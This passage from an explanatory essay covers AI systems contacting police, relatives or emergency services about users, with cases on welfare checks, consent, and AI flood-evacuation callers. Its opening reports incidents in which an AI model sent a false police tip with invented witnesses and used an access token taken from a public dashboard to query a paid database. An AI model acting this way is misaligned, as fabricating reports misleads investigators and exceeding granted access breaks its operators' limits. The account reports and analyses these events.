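Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who say they heard about it on 7 October, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete.

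Anthropic says the model was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it adds that further analysis may change this explanation. Nothing suggests the tip was a clumsy attempt to help solve a murder, so there was no good intention to weigh against the harm.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a broader explanation from Anthropic, that most of the incidents it disclosed were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits some of the other incidents better than the one in Philadelphia. In one of them, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In Philadelphia, the model had no restriction to work around, since Anthropic's list of things it must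 not do didn't include sending a tip to the police.

A list of forbidden acts will always have gaps. For anything that reaches an emergency service, it is safer for the agent to send nothing unless someone entitled to make the report has asked it to. This rule would sometimes stop a useful report. But the public can already phone the police, so a missing AI tip usually does little harm, while invented witnesses give detectives a reason to doubt real ones.

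Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of all these incidents minimal. That seems fair for the tip, since nobody read it. The company has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also built tools that blocked every incident in the report in testing, though new incidents are much harder to catch. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the disclosure underlined the need for independent checks.

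### Alerts to relatives and police

Some AI services contact other people about a user on purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative when an adult user seems to be at risk of suicide. It works in five steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring looks for conversations that suggest a serious risk.
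3. ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation first.
4. Trained staff review the conversation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
5. If they see a serious risk, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in, but no part of the chat.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The user consents in advance, while calm, for a time when they may not be thinking clearly. This avoids most of the objections to acting without permission, but it can't help people who never sign up, and someone in serious trouble may have nobody to name. An hour can also be too long to wait. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, tells users not to rely on the feature as an emergency service.

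The help page also warns that an alert may not reflect what the person is really feeling, but gives no error rate. An invented example shows why the rate matters. Suppose 100 of a million users are in serious danger, and the monitoring catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 people. More than nine in ten flagged users are then safe. If reviewers dismiss 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones, about 181 alerts go out. About 100 of those are false, so most alerts would be wrong even with good software and careful staff.

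Whether a hundred false alarms are acceptable depends on who gets the alerts. If they go to a sister or a friend, a hundred people would have an awkward phone call, which seems a minor harm if it means reaching 81 people in danger. Sending armed police on a hundred unnecessary visits would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. The threshold for threats to others looked too high after February 2026, when a user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned that user in June 2025 over violent conversations but had decided that the case did not justify telling the police. It later said that it would have reported the user under its revised rules. Nobody can know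 whether a report would have prevented the killings, but the case suggests that holding back is not always the cautious choice.

Facebook has gone further with suicide risk. In 2017 it began using AI to find worrying posts, and its staff asked local police to check on some of the people who wrote them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure counts visits, whether or not the person was in danger. The New York Times described a woman who told the officer that she was not thinking of killing herself but had to go to hospital for an assessment anyway. She may have been hiding the truth, and a police officer at the door has no good way to tell.

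#### When a welfare check goes wrong

A welfare check is a police visit to find out whether someone is safe. In October 2019 a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, saw Atatiana Jefferson's front door open in the middle of the night and phoned the police's non-emergency line. Officers walked around the house without announcing themselves. Jefferson, who was inside playing video games with her eight-year-old nephew, heard someone outside and picked up her handgun. An officer shot her dead through the window. A jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2022.

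The neighbour meant well and had reported exactly what he saw. But Jefferson had good reason to fear a stranger in her garden at night, and the officer saw only a threat. Her death shows that an alert can end in the death of the person it was meant to help, though one case can't show how dangerous these checks are on average, and many of them surely find someone who needs help. Officers could have asked the neighbour what he had seen and who lived there, whereas an AI alert may come from a system that has only what someone typed.

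Police can also break a promise they made to get someone's cooperation. In Rhode Island, Edward Caniglia put a gun on the table during an argument with his wife and told her to shoot him. She was reasonably worried and asked police for a welfare check. Caniglia agreed to go to hospital, but he said he did so only because officers had promised to leave his guns alone. They took the guns after he left. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him, holding that looking after people's welfare does not give police a general right to enter homes without a warrant. People who hear what happened to him have a reason to tell police less.

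### The case for acting without consent, and the case against

Sometimes a person would die if the system asked for permission first. Many phones can now detect a car crash, sound an alarm, and call emergency services if the owner doesn't respond. An unconscious driver can't agree to the call but would almost certainly want it, and a conscious one can cancel it. Even this well-designed system makes mistakes. In the winter of 2022–23, emergency dispatchers in Colorado received a wave of automatic calls from the phones and watches of skiers who had only fallen over. The false calls didn't harm the skiers, but each one took a dispatcher's time away from real emergencies.

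Infection gives a different reason for overriding a refusal. A person with Ebola who stays at home puts relatives and neighbours at risk without their consent, so the patient's refusal can't settle the matter alone. This supports some compulsion, but not every form of it, as the quarantine of West Point showed. Someone still has to judge how large the danger is and whether a gentler measure would work, and decide how the family will get food in the meantime.

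However, a nurse who misjudges a household harms only that one, while a model with the same blind spot will misjudge every similar household on the same night. Some people also confide more readily in a machine than in a person. If users learn that a chatbot calls the police, some of those in most danger will probably tell it less, and the loss will be hard to measure because there will be no record of what they held back.

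The remaining objection is about standing, the authority to decide for someone else. A doctor gets it from the law, a mayor gets it from an election, and a sister has some because she is family. A company's software has none of its own. Defenders of intervention can answer that a passer-by has no special authority either, yet may break down the door of a burning house. They are right, and the same should hold for a machine when the danger is plain, nobody else can act in time, and the machine does only what the danger requires. But few of the cases that divide people meet these conditions, because in most of them a human could take over within minutes.

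Whether an AI system acts on its own should probably depend on whether the person can answer. If someone is unresponsive, the system can reasonably call for help. If someone can answer and says no, the system should pass the decision to a human with the authority to make it. That human may have good grounds to overrule the refusal when the danger is mostly to others or to a child.

### A household that won't leave

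Suppose a county uses an AI caller to tell people to leave before a flood. A man answers, and the caller tells him that it is a machine, which he has a right to know. He says "no" and hangs up.

When a man refuses to leave, the caller doesn't yet know why. He may think the call is a scam, then leave ten minutes later because his brother phones. He may want to go but have no car, like many of the people who stayed in New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Or he may understand the forecast and prefer to guard his house. Wilkinson and Fairhead's warning about Ebola patients applies here, because a system that records all three cases as "refused" will send the wrong help in at least two of them. The caller also hasn't heard from anyone else in the house, and the man may have turned down a rescue for a mother upstairs who can't walk.

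A better caller would therefore ask, before giving up, what would make it possible for him to leave and who else is at home. It would offer to connect him to a person and give him a number he could check against the county's website. It should not exaggerate the danger to get him out, because if the flood turns out smaller, he and everyone he tells will remember the exaggeration. It can still be blunt about the real danger. Before Hurricane Helene, the sheriff's office in Taylor County, Florida, asked residents who were staying to write their names and dates of birth on an arm or leg in permanent marker so that officials could identify their bodies.

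If he still refuses, the county can respect his decision, have a person phone him, or send officers to remove him. In an invented example, the AI caller reaches 2,000 households twelve hours before a flood is due, and 300 refuse to leave. The water has an 80 per cent chance of reaching them, and if it does, one person will die for every 200 households that stayed. The county has five spare crews. Each can either phone six households an hour and persuade a third of them to leave, or remove two households an hour by force.

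| What the crews do | Extra homes emptied | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Phone every home that refused | 100 | 0.40 |
| Remove people by force | 120 | 0.48 |

Force prevents slightly more deaths in this flood. But suppose it also makes one in twenty of the 1,700 cooperative households ignore the next warning, because they watched police drag a neighbour out and the water never came. In an equally dangerous flood, ignoring the warning in those 85 homes would lead to 0.34 extra deaths, about four times as many as force prevented compared with phoning. While crews were removing people by force, they also couldn't drive anyone who wanted a lift.

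Whether force prevents more deaths than phoning depends on how persuasive the human callers are. If they persuaded only one household in ten to leave, phoning would prevent 0.12 deaths and force would prevent 0.14 after subtracting the later loss, which is about the same. Force also looks better if crews use it only where a child or a dependent adult is inside, because that needs far fewer visits and the person at risk hasn't chosen to stay. But finding those homes depends on people telling the caller the truth about who is there, and they are more likely to do so if they expect a wheelchair van to come rather than the police.

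In this example, a competent adult alone in the house has a 1 in 250 chance of dying. That is a serious risk, but adults take serious risks for their own reasons, so the county's best course is to make sure he knows the risk, leave the offer open and call again while the road is still passable. The case for letting him stay is weaker if rescuers will have to risk their lives for him later, and the county should tell him that too.

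### What makes a refusal workable

People can only meaningfully refuse an AI system if they have an alternative. A human alternative has to be nearly as fast as the AI system, because someone whose street floods tonight can't wait two weeks for a helpline to respond.

Aid programmes face a harder problem, because people have an incentive to refuse a score they expect to go against them. If Togo had let applicants ask for a visit instead of a phone-based score, many who were too well off to qualify might have asked for one. An agency could deal with this by reserving, say, a tenth of its places for people who refuse or dispute the score, and having staff check them in person. These visits would cost money, but some would find households the programme was meant for, because the phone-based method missed many of the poorest people.

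People who refuse an AI system must also still get aid. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported on how the UN refugee agency and the Bangladeshi government had registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled massacres by Myanmar's army. The agency and the government collected the refugees' fingerprints and other details, and Bangladesh passed data on hundreds of thousands of them to Myanmar, to assess whether they could return. The agency said staff had asked for permission to share the data and had explained that people could say no and still get aid. Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them the data would be shared with Myanmar. Their receipts had a box ticked to show that they had agreed to this, but the text was in English, which most of them couldn't read.

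Twenty-four interviews can't show what staff told everyone else. But even after an honest explanation, a refugee who gets food from the same desk that asks for a fingerprint would have to guess whether it is safe to refuse, and with children to feed she probably wouldn't test it. It would help to give people their aid card first and have someone who can't take it away ask for their data on another day.

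Responders can also learn from refusals what is wrong with a service. Some people stayed behind during Katrina because shelters and rescuers wouldn't take their pets. In 2006 Congress passed a law requiring state and local evacuation plans to provide for pets, which removed a reason for refusing that persuasion could not have addressed. An AI caller could collect such reasons from thousands of homes in an evening. They are useful only if they are recorded in people's own words and a named official has to say publicly what will change. The names of those who refused don't need to be kept for long. A permanent list of households that defied the government would be open to misuse, and fear of being on it would stop others from answering honestly.

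### Community-in-the-loop

All of this treats refusal as a choice each household makes after someone else has designed the system. McElhinney wants people affected by crises to have a say earlier. Many organisations promise a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in or supervises what an AI system does, but that person may be a technical adviser at headquarters. Under McElhinney's "community-in-the-loop" approach, the people whom a system affects would help to design it, decide where to use it and oversee it. They would influence its basic structure and what it must never do, and could have a human review and correct a decision.

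Most of these decisions can be made before an emergency, when there is more time. During one, a committee that takes a month to agree on the wording of a warning could lead to deaths. Residents can decide in the dry season whether an AI caller may tell the police about a refusal, and who should phone people back. The clinics in Sierra Leone had likewise met with residents well before Ebola came. McElhinney also advises agencies to build on their existing complaint and feedback channels, because aid budgets are too tight for separate ones for AI. An agency that arrives in a new place mid-crisis, without these arrangements, can still limit the AI to tasks that people can easily ignore or undo, such as giving information, until it has consulted residents.

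The more damaging criticism is that consultation is often for show. McElhinney partly agrees, and says AI could make this worse. An agency short of money may use software to re-analyse old surveys and complaints instead of talking to people, which can create "a false sense of participation" and replace current views with outdated ones. For example, a family that asked for blankets last year may now want to know why a computer took it off the list.

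A simple test of residents' influence is whether the agency can name something it changed or dropped because they objected. People whose views agencies have ignored before, like the refugees in Kakuma, have good reason not to turn up again. McElhinney offers no evidence yet that the approach makes AI systems safer or better trusted. The Sierra Leone trial gives some reason for optimism, but it tested clinics, where residents could see for themselves whether the nurses had become more polite.

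Communities also disagree among themselves. When villages in Guinea cut their bridges to keep out the Ebola teams, they also isolated neighbours who wanted treatment. A council of elders could reject a flood-warning system that many women would use, or accept a phone-tracking system that frightens a minority. Community control works best for decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as what data the system collects and who can see it. Each household should still decide for itself whether to answer a call, accept money or evacuate, whatever the community has decided.
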